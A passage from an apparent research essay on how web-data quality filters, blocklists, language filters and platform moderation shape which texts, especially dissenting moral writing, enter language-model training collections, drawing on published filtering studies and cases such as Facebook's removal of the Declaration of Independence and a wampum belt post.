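The developers trained the small model on 410,000 of Llama's grades and tested it on the other 50,000. Its F1 score for identifying pages that Llama had graded 3 or higher was 0.82. The developers then scored all of FineWeb, rounded the scores to whole numbers and dropped every page below 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or about 9%. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, or 36%, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), a paper on another collection built from FineWeb.

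The developers chose a cutoff of 3 because models trained on the text that passed it had the best overall test results. Most of the gain came on exam-like tests. Accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 46% to 57%.

Other developers have adopted both the collection and the method. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a model trained partly on FineWeb-Edu, and *Judging Quality Across Languages* (2025) extends the grading to 35 languages. The German-first model in *From Data to Device* uses a German version with a threshold of 2, because raising it to 3 brought no further improvement. The stricter threshold is therefore not always necessary, and the choice largely determines whether a filter keeps text that Llama would grade 2.

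### DCLM's examples of good text

The main alternative, usually called DCLM, comes from *DataComp-LM*. Its developers trained a simple classifier on examples of good text and random web pages, as OpenAI had, and wrote no definition of quality. Their examples of good text were very different from OpenAI's. Some came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The rest were highly rated posts from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit community where people ask for simple explanations. They trained the classifier on about 200,000 documents of each class and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

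The developers chose these examples by testing alternatives. A model trained on the selected pages averaged 41.0 across 22 tests, compared with 37.5 when the examples imitated GPT-3's and 35.7 when they came from Wikipedia alone. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score to 38.7. The developers also found that people's judgements of quality were of limited use in picking training data. Such sets of examples reflect the values of the people who build them, as Ziems and colleagues write, and these developers mainly valued success in tests.

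A denunciation doesn't read much like a chatbot's answer or a friendly explanation. But Reddit posts are informal and often personal, so DCLM's classifier may penalise the word "I" less than a filter trained on encyclopedias would.

The two filters also disagree. *Nemotron-CC* (2024), which describes a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia, applied both to the same snapshot of Common Crawl and listed the 1,000 leading websites among each filter's high-quality pages. Only 368 sites were on both lists. Nvidia therefore combined several classifiers to find more good pages, which also gives an unusual page more than one chance to be included.

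### Why rarity alone doesn't lower a score

Dissenting moral text is rare, and it might seem that a classifier would reject it for that reason. In theory it shouldn't. Suppose a classifier trains on equal numbers of reference texts and ordinary web pages, and makes the best possible use of them. Its score for a text *x* is then

s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

where p_HQ(x) is the text's likelihood under the reference corpus ("high quality") and p_LQ(x) is its likelihood under ordinary web text ("low quality"). Dividing the top and bottom by p_LQ(x) gives r / (r + 1), where *r* is the ratio of the two likelihoods. Only the ratio matters.

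Suppose that tracts against an accepted practice, written as patient explanations, make up 3 in every million documents of the reference corpus and 1 in every million web pages. Such a tract would score 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Product reviews are far more common, at perhaps 10,000 per million in the reference corpus and 90,000 per million on the web, but they would score 10,000 / (10,000 + 90,000) = 0.10. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would keep the tract and drop the reviews.

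Suppose the author makes the same argument in an angry blog post. Such posts are just as rare in the reference corpus, at 3 per million, but there are 27 per million on the web. The post scores 3 / (3 + 27) = 0.10, the same as a product review. It fails because posts like it are nine times as common on the web as in the reference corpus, and it would still score 0.10 if they were a thousand times rarer in both.

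Real classifiers fall short of this ideal. If the tract appeared at the frequencies invented here, DCLM's 200,000 examples of each class would contain, on average, 0.6 tracts among the good texts and 0.2 among the web pages. A classifier trained on one such tract or none has to score tracts by the words they share with other kinds of text. The formula also doesn't directly describe FineWeb-Edu, whose small model is trained to reproduce grades instead of separating two classes.

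### What strict filtering moves away from

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence against the assumption, common among developers, that a filter like DCLM's works by finding web pages that resemble the reference corpus. For each of five reference sets, the researchers trained small models on increasingly strict selections of web text. Stricter selection generally improved the models' scores on a test of school science. If the filter had been finding pages similar to the reference texts, stricter selection should also have kept improving how well the models predicted those texts. With four of the five sets, the predictions eventually got worse. With two sets, models trained on the strictest selections predicted the reference texts less well than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

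The ratio explains this result, because a page can score high either by being likely under the reference corpus or by being unlikely under ordinary web text. Strict filters depend heavily on the second, so the pages they keep resemble only the part of the reference corpus least like the web. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality filtering is about "removing the 'bad', not only imitating the 'good'". They recommend using it to remove bad data on a large scale rather than to select a tiny set of top-scoring pages.

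This supports the counterargument that filters mainly remove junk, and weakens the claim that they admit only imitations of Wikipedia or a chatbot. But "bad" here means typical of the web sample, and DCLM's developers had already used simple rules to remove much of the spam and broken text from that sample. The bad examples were therefore a random selection of fairly readable pages, which would include complaints and quarrels as well as shop listings. A tract in an unusual form might score well by comparison, but one that reads like many other angry posts would not.

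A second experiment tested whether the score measures general quality. If it did, training on high-scoring pages should help a model even with low-scoring ones. That was largely true when the researchers made bad text by scrambling word order, but not when they used the classifier's own ranking. Pages with middling scores even prepared a model better for the top 5% of pages than those top pages did, possibly because they were more varied. Nait Saada and colleagues think the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

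Length is one of the features a classifier can pick up. When the reference set consisted of short chatbot answers, the classifier gave short pages higher scores. The replica of GPT-3's filter, applied to school newspapers, gave higher scores to longer articles. Whether a long tract benefits from its length therefore depends on which examples the developers chose.

### The same page in Wikipedia's style

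If style matters this much, rewriting a page without changing its content should change its score. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this by having a language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They instructed it to keep every fact, add nothing and stay close to the original length. The mean score on FineWeb-Edu's scale rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Mean scores from two similar Nvidia classifiers rose more, from 1.17 to 1.60 and from 1.18 to 1.59.

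After rewriting, about 7% of pages crossed FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 according to the paper's abstract, but 6% according to its main text, which gives 7% for one of the Nvidia classifiers. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of FineWeb's text.

One rewritten page was a customer's review of tea with chocolate chips in it. In the original, the customer calls it "one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had". The new version has a heading and a statement that "a user" prepared the tea, but no new information. Its score rose from 0.52 to 2.76, which FineWeb-Edu's developers would have rounded up to a passing score. A page about a classroom activity on binary code, which originally scored 4.17, barely changed.

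Defenders of the filter could say that some of the increase is deserved, since the grading instructions favour coherent, well-organised writing and rewriting may have tidied up some messy pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors, so their figures are approximate. But the tea review was already clear, and changing it to the third person did not make it more useful to a school.

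Some of the problem seems to come from the large model that supplies the grades. Three people graded each of 100 pages by FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below Llama 3.1's. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller. The results also don't show whether Llama overrates some opinions more than others.

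The tea review is the most revealing case for dissenters. An advocate who writes in the third person, or has an editor who does, can get the same argument past the filter more easily. The former prisoner who posted about solitary confinement could also replace "I" with "a prisoner", but he would lose the authority of having experienced it himself.

The classifiers may also score a long page mainly on its opening. All three use the same underlying model, which can process only 512 tokens (roughly 400 words) at a time. An old pamphlet on a university's website might therefore pass because of a modern introduction, while a copy without the introduction fails.

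Some developers now rewrite pages that the filter would reject. *From Data to Device* describes using a model to rewrite German pages that scored between 1.5 and 2, just below the threshold, as expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blog posts. Rewriting reduced the text from about 84 billion tokens to 73 billion. The developers think the missing text was probably repetitive, colloquial or not educational. A sermon that scored 1.8 would get into the training data this way, but the rewrite might remove its refrains.

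### A manifesto, a sermon and an encyclopedia entry

How much the form of a text matters can be estimated from a study of web pages in general. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted a collection of 200 billion tokens by topic and by format. They then used each filter to select its 30 billion highest-scoring tokens, or 15% of the total. The shares they report before and after filtering imply roughly these survival rates:

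| | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| All text | 15% | 15% |
| *By format* | | |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 63% | 29% |
| Essays, editorials and memoirs by professional writers | 31% | 25% |
| News articles | 11% | 7% |
| Personal blogs | 11% | 17% |
| Transcripts of speeches, interviews and podcasts | 10% | 31% |
| Comment sections and forums | 8% | 22% |
| Spam and advertisements | 3% | 10% |
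| *By topic* | | |
| Religion | 25% | 18% |
| Politics, including protest and activism | 16% | 24% |

The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM filters both remove spam at a high rate, and neither removes political pages more often than the average page. Both tend to remove news, although GPT-3's filter gave professional journalism high scores. They differ most on informal and spoken language, which DCLM keeps at two to three times FineWeb-Edu's rate.

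Wettig and colleagues have no category for manifestos or sermons, so any figure for them is an inference. One rough method is to multiply the effect of the topic by the effect of the format. FineWeb-Edu keeps political pages at 1.08 times the overall rate and personal blogs at 0.71 times, which suggests that about 11% of political blog posts survive. The same calculation for three texts on one cause gives:

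| | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|
| Manifesto on a personal blog | 11% | 27% |
| Transcript of a sermon | 17% | 36% |
| Encyclopedia entry, filed under politics | 68% | 45% |

These estimates assume that topic and format act independently. They also assume that the filters treat a dissenting sermon like any other sermon, so the estimates can't show a bias against dissent within a genre. The released version of FineWeb-Edu uses a stricter filter than the 15% cutoff in this experiment, so its survival rates are lower.

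Even so, the two filters differ considerably. FineWeb-Edu is about six times as likely to keep the encyclopedia entry as the manifesto, while DCLM is less than twice as likely. DCLM also keeps the manifesto about as often as it keeps professional essays, which counts against the premise that it removes dissenting writing. FineWeb-Edu fits the premise better, at least for dissenters who preach or blog. Data filtered with it would contain far more descriptions of a cause than arguments for it. Whether a description can replace the original is a question about training.

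*The FineWeb Datasets* gives further evidence of the same preference. It compares models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The FineWeb-Edu models did better on Wikipedia's coverage of history and religion, but worse on Reddit and on 4chan, a forum known for extremism, and much worse on tweets. Perplexity rose from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English and from 99 to 192 on tweets labelled white. The filter made the models worse at predicting ordinary informal language as well as extremist forums.

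Wettig and colleagues also tested how much of each filter's benefit comes from the mix of topics and formats it selects. They trained a model on randomly chosen pages, mixed in the same proportions of topic and format that FineWeb-Edu produces. This model achieved 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average improvement in tests. The same method achieved only 35% of DCLM's improvement. Most of FineWeb-Edu's improvement therefore doesn't require choosing better pages within each topic and format.

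Developers could instead set a quota for each kind of page and use the filter only to choose pages within each quota. Wettig and colleagues tried this with quotas tuned to two tests, and the average score with FineWeb-Edu rose from 54.2% to 56.2%. But quotas don't automatically protect dissent. Theirs cut transcripts from 2.5% of the collection to 0.1%, because speeches and interviews hardly helped with either test. Ranking pages within topics, as the developers of Olmo 3 did, helps only partly, because the filter still compares a sermon about prisons with an encyclopedia article about prisons.

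### Political slant

Evidence on the political slant of these filters is indirect. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to label samples from several open collections as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Every collection had more left-leaning than right-leaning documents.

| | Politically engaged | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
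|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 6.2% | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | 4.5% | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 (most of Olmo 3's pretraining) | 6.0% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 (the last part of it) | 4.9% | 1.66 |

The table offers little support for the suspicion a conservative critic might have that quality classifiers cause the imbalance. RefinedWeb's developers used no quality classifier, yet their collection leans further left than Dolma 3, whose developers used one much like DCLM's. Dolmino 3 is more strictly filtered than Dolma 3 and has a smaller share of political writing, but nearly the same balance between left and right. Positions on eight policy issues were also similar across the collections, which Ceron and colleagues read as a sign that developers' choices may have only a limited effect on a collection's overall politics.

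The comparison is loose because the collections differ in sources and dates as well as filters. A proper test would label the same pages before and after a single filter. The labelling models also recognised only 59% of the left-leaning articles in a set of news articles, compared with 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger. And most left-leaning and right-leaning writing takes positions that millions of people already hold, so a filter could leave the balance between them unchanged and still drop most of the writing about a cause that neither side has taken up.

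## What the discarded pages mostly are

Word lists and classifiers account for a small part of what developers throw away, though they attract most of the criticism. Most discarded pages fail cruder tests first, because they are in another language, contain almost no text, or consist largely of repeated lines. A few developers publish counts of what they remove at each stage, and these counts are the strongest evidence for the counterargument that filters mainly remove junk.

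### Three pipelines, stage by stage

The table gives the share of all crawled pages that each stage removed in three English collections. The FLUX figures come from about 235 million pages of a single 2025 crawl.

| | RefinedWeb | Olmo 3 | FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address lists | counted with language | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| Language filter | 52% | 2.4% | 66% |
| Rules on length, symbols, repetition and the like | 24% | 81% | 17% |
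| Pages left before removing duplicates | 23% | 15% | 16% |

Penedo and colleagues write in a caption that RefinedWeb's filtering removed 24% "of remaining" pages for poor quality and 12% as duplicates. These figures must be shares of the original crawl, because elsewhere the paper says that filtering halves the pages that reach it and removing duplicates halves the rest. About 12% of the original crawl survived both steps.

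The language filter removed 66% of pages in FLUX and 2.4% in Olmo 3, a difference due mainly to the order of the stages. *Olmo 3* ran the filter late because it was the slowest step, and by then the other rules had removed most foreign-language pages. As the paper points out, the order doesn't affect which pages survive. It does affect the recorded reason for discarding each page, which is only the first test the page failed. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which started from 248.4 billion pages, also ran its language filter late. Earlier steps had removed about 72% of the pages, and the language filter removed half of the rest. After a further round of quality rules, 9.5% of the original pages remained.

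According to *FLUX*, 9 million pages had too few words. They averaged 52 tokens, or roughly 40 words, which is enough for a slogan but hardly enough for an argument. The pages that failed the repetition rules averaged about 1,300 tokens, compared with 990 for the surviving pages. One common rule drops a page if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates, which could remove a chant or a litany but rarely a pamphlet. In Olmo 3, two thirds of the pages that passed all the rules were exact copies of other pages, and the developers kept one of each.

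A pipeline for English also drops Portuguese essays, whether they oppose or defend an accepted practice. The German-first pipeline in *From Data to Device* kept only 0.83% of one crawl after its language filter. Language filters therefore remove nearly all dissent in other languages, but they also remove nearly all recipes in those languages, so this loss doesn't support the claim that filtering selectively removes dissent.

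### Addresses and banned words

The filters aimed at harmful content remove much less. Penedo and colleagues took their blocklist of 4.6 million domains from a university in Toulouse, and about 99% of the entries are adult sites. Only 390 are listed under "hate, racism". The list matched 0.73% of the pages in a test set of 832 million.

The mistaken entries, such as the blogging platforms, covered fewer than 100 domains but accounted for a significant part of the matches. Penedo and colleagues inspected every domain with more than 4,000 matches and took the harmless ones off the list. A former prisoner's blog on a big free platform would therefore pass the corrected list. A small campaign site listed by mistake would probably stay blocked, because nobody checked domains with fewer matches.

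Banned words also account for few discards in most pipelines. The German developers' profanity filter removed 0.9% of the pages that reached it, while their rules on whole documents had removed 77%. The C4 word list removed 7.6% of pages, which is at the high end.

### What readers found in the discards

A direct test would have people read a random sample of discarded pages and count the spam, advertising, pornography and usable prose. Such audits are rare. The closest is in *mOSCAR* (Futeral, Zebaze and colleagues, 2024), which describes a collection of web pages and images in 163 languages. Its toxicity filter dropped any page with at least two different words from a list, which removed between 0.5% and 2.1% of pages, depending on how much text a language had. The researchers read 1,000 of the removed pages in English and 1,000 in French, and reported that 568 contained toxic content.

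It's unclear whether the 568 is a total for both languages or a figure for each, so the toxic share could be 28% or 57%. Even at the higher figure, 43% of the pages contained nothing toxic. That is a poor result for a filter that already required two matches instead of one. But Futeral and colleagues counted only the toxic pages, so the harmless ones could be anything from shop listings to essays.

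Other checks use software. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a collection of European Portuguese, took 10,000 pages removed by each filter and measured how well language models predicted them. Pages removed by the general quality rules were harder to predict than pages that had survived, which suggests broken or unnatural text, though a manifesto in dialect might also be hard to predict. The repetitive pages were the easiest to predict, as one would expect. However, the test used the pages that broke each rule most severely, so it can't show what pages near the threshold are like.

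Borderline pages can fail for reasons unrelated to their content. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites that consist mostly of machine-generated text, started with the rules used for Dolma. One rule drops a page if more than half of its lines don't end in punctuation. The study stopped using it to reject pages because it removed many valid texts that had long menus or footers. Such a rule is more likely to remove an essay on a cluttered amateur site than the same essay on a newspaper's site.

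Some developers now spell out what they regard as junk. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a tool for cleaning web pages. The tool's developers had a language model judge the results, with instructions to reject spam, link lists, error messages, advertisements and garbled text, and to keep anything a reader could learn from, including "arguments, stories, discussions". An angry tract clearly meets that standard, though it might not meet FineWeb-Edu's.

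### Seven filters and the names they lost

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared filters on the same five samples of about 103,000 English pages each, taken from an August 2024 crawl. Software found the people mentioned on those pages and matched them to a database of 10.8 million people drawn mainly from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. Each sample contained about 128,000 such mentions. The ranges below cover four groups: men and women of Western origin, and men and women of post-colonial origin.

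| Filter | Mentions lost |
|---|---|
| Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google | 0.11–0.13% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3–0.9% |
| profanity-check, the Pile's toxicity classifier | 0.2–0.9% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4–0.9% |
| Shutterstock word list | 1.6–4.2% |
| Quality classifier trained on Wikipedia | 11–17% |
| Quality classifier trained on pages linked from Reddit | 33–45% |

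The quality classifiers removed far more text than the filters designed to catch harm, but they kept a larger share of the sentences flagged as harmful than of sentences overall. The Wikipedia classifier kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged. (The 90.5% is from the paper's table. The text gives 93.5%.) The Reddit classifier kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

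Given this result, defenders can't claim that quality filters clear out abuse, and critics can't easily claim that they punish harsh language. But the result depends on what the other filters had flagged, and some of that was harmless. The five most common matches from the hate-speech list were "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". A biography of Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist who escaped from slavery, could hardly avoid the word "slave", and "married to" is common in biographies.

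Some of the other losses fit the counterargument well. Both word lists and all three toxicity classifiers removed more mentions of women than of men. Among Western women, those filters removed mentions of pornographic actors most often, though that occupation wasn't among the five most common before filtering. The quality classifiers removed more mentions of men.

Another reason the rates for the word lists are low is that Stranisci and Hardmeier counted a mention as lost only if its own sentence contained a listed word. C4's rule would have removed the whole page.

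The study is good evidence of how strict each filter is, but weak evidence of which opinions the filters remove, because it counts names rather than arguments. A case against solitary confinement may name nobody, even though a page of celebrity gossip may name thirty people. An essay that praises David Walker counts the same as one that calls him a criminal. The method also finds only people with a Wikidata entry, so it misses dissenters nobody has written about.

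### Shops, churches and activists

Lucy and colleagues come closer, because they grouped pages by who published them. They used each website's "about" page to identify its owner, then ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from the same site. One filter used the rules on length, symbols, repetition and common English words that DeepMind published in 2021 with its language model Gopher. It removed about 28% of all pages.

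| Owner's topic, occupation or region | Pages removed by the Gopher rules |
|---|---|
| Fashion | 47% |
| Jewellery designers | 42% |
| Online shops | 40% |
| Eastern Asia | 31% |
| Northern Europe | 26% |
| Writing and books | 21% |
| Personal blogs | 19% |
| Law firms | 19% |
| Atheists | 16% |

The rules usually discarded pages for being too short, since a shop page often contains only a few product names and a photograph. This evidence suggests that the rules don't remove text written in paragraphs, whatever its subject.

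The other nine filters give scores, so Lucy and colleagues looked at which pages scored in the top or bottom tenth. Pages from shops, estate agents and cleaning companies scored badly on several of the quality classifiers. This fits Nait Saada and colleagues' conclusion that such filters mostly remove bad pages.

Religious sites did well. A filter based on how well a model of Wikipedia predicts a page put 19% of their pages in its top tenth. A classifier that identifies English put 31% of missionaries' pages and 29% of youth pastors' pages in its top tenth. The data has no category for charities. The nearest are local community groups and clubs, and a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites put 20% of the groups' pages and 23% of the clubs' pages in its top tenth. The researchers' software recognised "activist" as an occupation, but it isn't among the ten most favoured or ten most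 penalised of the 780 roles for any filter. Activists' pages therefore probably fall somewhere in the wide range between those of correspondents and those of home inspectors.

Personal blogs are the main exception. The classifier trained on Wikipedia's citations, a method used for Meta's LLaMA and the open collection RedPajama, put 21% of bloggers' pages in its bottom tenth, the highest share for any of the 50 topics. The replica of GPT-3's filter put 16% of them in its bottom tenth and 16% in its top tenth. Whether the former prisoner's post survives could therefore depend on its details and on which company does the filtering.

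The language filters had the clearest regional bias. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Many of the affected pages mixed English with another language or contained names that led the software to misidentify the language. A page in both English and Chinese can be removed for this reason whether it carries a group's complaints or advertises machine parts for export.

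A random page from an activist's website may be a list of meeting times, so these rates are only weak evidence of how the filters treat arguments. Topic, region, length and type of owner together explained at most 12% of the variation in the quality classifiers' scores.

### Both fractions

The counterargument is right about what makes up most of the discards. These pipelines mostly drop text in other languages, near-empty pages, repetitive text and duplicates, and much of the rest is commercial text.

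The removal rate for dissenting moral text is still unknown, because none of these studies ran a filter on texts already known to be dissenting. A filter that drops few pages overall could still remove most of the dissent. If it drops a fraction *r* of all pages, and dissenting texts are a fraction *d* of all pages, the removal rate for dissent can be anything up to *r* ÷ *d*, or 100% if that is smaller. Suppose again that one page in 10,000 is dissenting. The address lists in FLUX dropped about 0.0065% of pages, so they could have removed at most 65% of the dissent, and only if every page they dropped was dissenting. A profanity filter that drops 0.9% of pages drops 90 times as many pages as there are dissenting texts, so it could remove all of them.

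Dissenting writing almost certainly doesn't make up most of the discarded pages, given what is on the lists. The results for atheists, missionaries and clubs also suggest that people with a cause keep more of their pages than the average website does. That average includes shops, but athesits' sites still do slightly better than sites about writing and books under the Gopher rules, losing 16% of their pages against 21%.

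### Undisclosed and shared filters

Outsiders need access to a company's filter to measure its removal rate. Stranisci and Hardmeier list seven models besides GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 whose reports mention no strategy for filtering harmful text: Alpaca, Zephyr, Grok-2, Jamba, Mixtral, Nova and Reka. The list slightly overstates the problem, since Alpaca and Zephyr are other developers' models with further training. Developers may also have used filters without reporting them. Google's report on Gemini mentions safety filtering "based on our policies" without describing the policies. Stranisci and Hardmeier think openness improved for a while after Bender and colleagues published their criticisms, then declined as developers turned to making models safe after pretraining.

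Developers who do publish often reuse the same filters. RefinedWeb, FLUX and *Fine PT-PT Web* use versions of the Gopher rules. RefinedWeb and FLUX also use the Toulouse blocklist, FLUX uses DCLM's quality classifier, and Olmo 3 reuses RefinedWeb's address list. According to a Mozilla Foundation report (2024), developers generally choose among ready-filtered versions of Common Crawl and give little thought to their limitations. Common Crawl now publishes labels showing which of its pages meet the quality standard of GneissWeb, another open collection, so users can select those pages without running a filter.

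When developers share a filter, their collections all lose the same texts. Suppose five developers each build a collection from the same crawl, which contains 1,000 dissenting texts, and each developer's filter drops 80% of them. The number of dissenting texts missing from all five collections depends on whether the filters make their errors independently or are the same filter.

| | Five independent filters | One shared filter |
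|---|---|---|
| Texts in each collection, on average | 200 | 200 |
| Texts in at least one collection | 672 | 200 |
| Texts in no collection | 328 | 800 |

The chance that a text is missing everywhere is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, with five independent filters and 80% with a shared one. Sharing a filter doesn't change how much a single model trains on, which is about 200 of the texts either way. It hurts people who consult several models hoping that one covers what another lacks, and developers who merge collections to fill gaps.

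Real filters lie between these extremes. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's samples, profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's toxicity classifier flagged. But it flagged 90% of those that Perspective flagged, so replacing Perspective with profanity-check would keep few of the sentences that Perspective removes.

Within one pipeline, independent errors can do harm instead. *CuraWeb* (2026) scores each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and drops it if any one score is too low. This cut the collection from 34.2 billion pages to 23.2 billion. If each score independently failed a fifth of dissenting texts, only 41% (0.8⁴) would pass all four. FLUX keeps a page if either of its two quality classifiers accepts it, so an unusual page that one rejects can still be kept.

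For anyone worried about dissent, one advantage of shared filters is that a single test or correction can apply to many collections. When Penedo and colleagues took the blogging platforms off their blocklist, later developers who copied the corrected list benefited too. Similarly, a researcher who ran a few hundred known dissenting texts, and as many ordinary essays, through DCLM's classifier would learn something about every collection that relies on it.

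## Platform moderation before the crawl

A better filter can't recover a post the crawler never collected. Much public argument now takes place on social media, where the company that runs the platform can moderate what people write by removing or demoting it. The audits of C4 and the other collections would miss anything lost this way, because they all start from pages a crawler had already found.

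### Deleted, demoted or out of reach

Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots, so a page deleted in June may survive in the May crawl, but a page deleted within an hour of being posted probably won't be in any of them. When a platform disables an account, everything the person posted there can disappear at once.

Demotion leaves a post online but ranks it low in other people's feeds or keeps it out of recommendations. A crawler doesn't read the feed, so it can still collect the post. But crawlers find pages through links, and fewer people see a demoted post and link to it, so demotion indirectly makes a crawler less likely to find it. A demoted link is also less likely to get the three Reddit points that GPT-2's developers required before they included the linked page in their training data. The postmasters who held back abolitionist papers in 1835 had a similar effect, since the papers still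 existed in New York but few Southerners could read them.

Some text stays online but out of a public crawler's reach for reasons other than moderation. A platform may show it only to people who have logged in, or the site may refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a file that tells automated visitors which pages they may read. A site that refuses crawlers withholds writing of every kind, so dissent is lost disproportionately only if dissenters gather on such sites more than other people do.

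Facebook does both, so a post that it wrongly deletes would rarely have reached Common Crawl anyway. Its moderation affects models trained on public crawls mainly through what people copy from Facebook to blogs and news sites. Facebook's owner, Meta, can train on the posts directly, so moderation works as the first filter for its own models. Brodsky (2026) reports in an opinion article, *The Data Makes it Undeniable*, that three US senators complained to Meta's chief executive in December 2025 that antisemitic posts left on Facebook were going into the company's AI training.

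### The Declaration of Independence, July 2018

In the summer of 2018 the *Liberty County Vindicator*, a small Texas newspaper, was posting the Declaration of Independence on Facebook in twelve daily parts. The first nine caused no trouble. On 2 July Facebook removed the tenth as hate speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook censored a post for ‘hate speech’* (2018). That part contained paragraphs 27 to 31, in which the colonists accuse George III of turning "the merciless Indian Savages" against them.

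The newspaper's managing editor, Casey Stinnett, believed that software had removed the post and that any human reviewer would have allowed it. Facebook didn't confirm this. Its spokesperson said that the phrase could break the hate speech rules, and that the mistake was failing to recognise the source of the quotation. McCarthy (2018), in *Did Facebook remove, censor the Declaration of Independence?*, established that Facebook restored the post and apologised on 3 July, a day after the removal. By then Stinnett had written about the removal, and Reason's *Facebook Algorithm Flags, Removes Declaration of Independence Text as Hate Speech* (2018) had brought the story to national attention. Facebook said only that it acted as soon as it saw the error, and didn't explain how it found out.

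No training collection lost anything, because the Declaration is on thousands of other websites. It was also hardly dissent by 2018, though it had been in 1776, and the removed passage shows that dissenting writing can mix grievance with prejudice. The same sentence accuses the king of exciting "domestic insurrections", which historians usually take to mean slave revolts. Stinnett's newspaper conceded that much in the passage "could be thought hateful". Facebook's explanation was that the phrase was acceptable because it came from a famous document, a defence that a new pamphlet with the same mixture would not have.

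The removal notice also warned that the newspaper could lose its account, according to InsideHook's *Facebook Algorithms Deemed Declaration of Independence Hate Speech*. Stinnett said that some of the paper's stories drew thousands of readers, but usually only after people had shared them on Facebook. An editor who relies on Facebook for readers has a good reason to leave out the next passage that Facebook might remove, and nobody can count what editors decide not to post.

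### The wampum belt, August 2021

In the second case, people made the error, and it took longer to correct. In early August 2021, an Indigenous North American artist posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional work of woven shells whose images record stories and agreements. Its title, in quotation marks, was "Kill the Indian/ Save the Man". The phrase comes from Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the first federal Indian boarding school in the United States. The belt depicted the story of Kamloops, a former residential school in British Columbia. That May, a First Nation had announced the discovery of unmarked graves there. The artist wrote that the "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

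According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, no user reported the post, but two of Meta's classifiers flagged it the day after it went up. One examined the content and gave only a weak indication of hate speech. The other predicted from contextual signals that many people would see the post, so the system sent it to a human reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region, who removed it the same day. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the same region agreed with the removal without knowing that anyone had contested it. Before its removal, the post had over 4,000 views and more than 50 shares.

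The artist then went to the Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. After the Board selected the case, Meta called the removal an "enforcement error" and restored the post on 27 August, roughly three weeks after taking it down. Meta didn't notify the artist until 30 September, two days after the Board asked to see the notification.

Meta's rules already allowed people to quote hate speech to condemn it, and Meta could not explain why two reviewers had missed this. Its internal guidance may have contributed. In it, Meta told reviewers to lean towards removal when a writer's purpose was unclear, and warned them that even stating the purpose clearly would not always be enough. The Board thought people could censor themselves if they were accused of hate speech for describing an atrocity and the accusation was confirmed on appeal.

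Like the Declaration, the belt is weak evidence about dissenting moral text. By 2021 Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission had condemned the residential schools, so the artist was attacking a practice that few people still defended. The exception for quoted hate speech works best when a reviewer can easily tell which side is wrong. It wouldn't help a writer like David Walker, whose threats to white Americans were in his own words.

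### Meta's estimates of its own mistakes

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excluded action against large spam attacks.

In January 2025 Meta changed its content rules and how it enforces them. It lifted some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender, and ended its American fact-checking programme. Its software would keep searching for illegal and severe material, but Meta would usually wait for a user to report a post before acting on lesser offences. It switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds for others, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. Meta reported that mistakes in the United States fell by half within a quarter. Its *Integrity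 Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

Later reports give worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. The table turns these into error rates.

| Period | Removals that were mistakes |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | 10–20%, excluding large spam attacks |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram |
| End of the first half of 2026 | About 9% on Facebook, about 8% on Instagram |

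The 2025 figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and the 2026 figures from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The trend was not entirely smooth, because Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief period in late 2025.

Some of the improvement comes from the rule change. Removing a post that the rules now permit is an error, but a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better. SMEX (2025), a digital rights organisation based in Beirut, argues that figures after January 2025 probably don't reflect what is happening on the platforms, because the new policy changed how Meta assesses hate speech. Meta also labels the samples itself, and acknowledges that its labellers make errors and that the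 measure covers most, but not all, removals.

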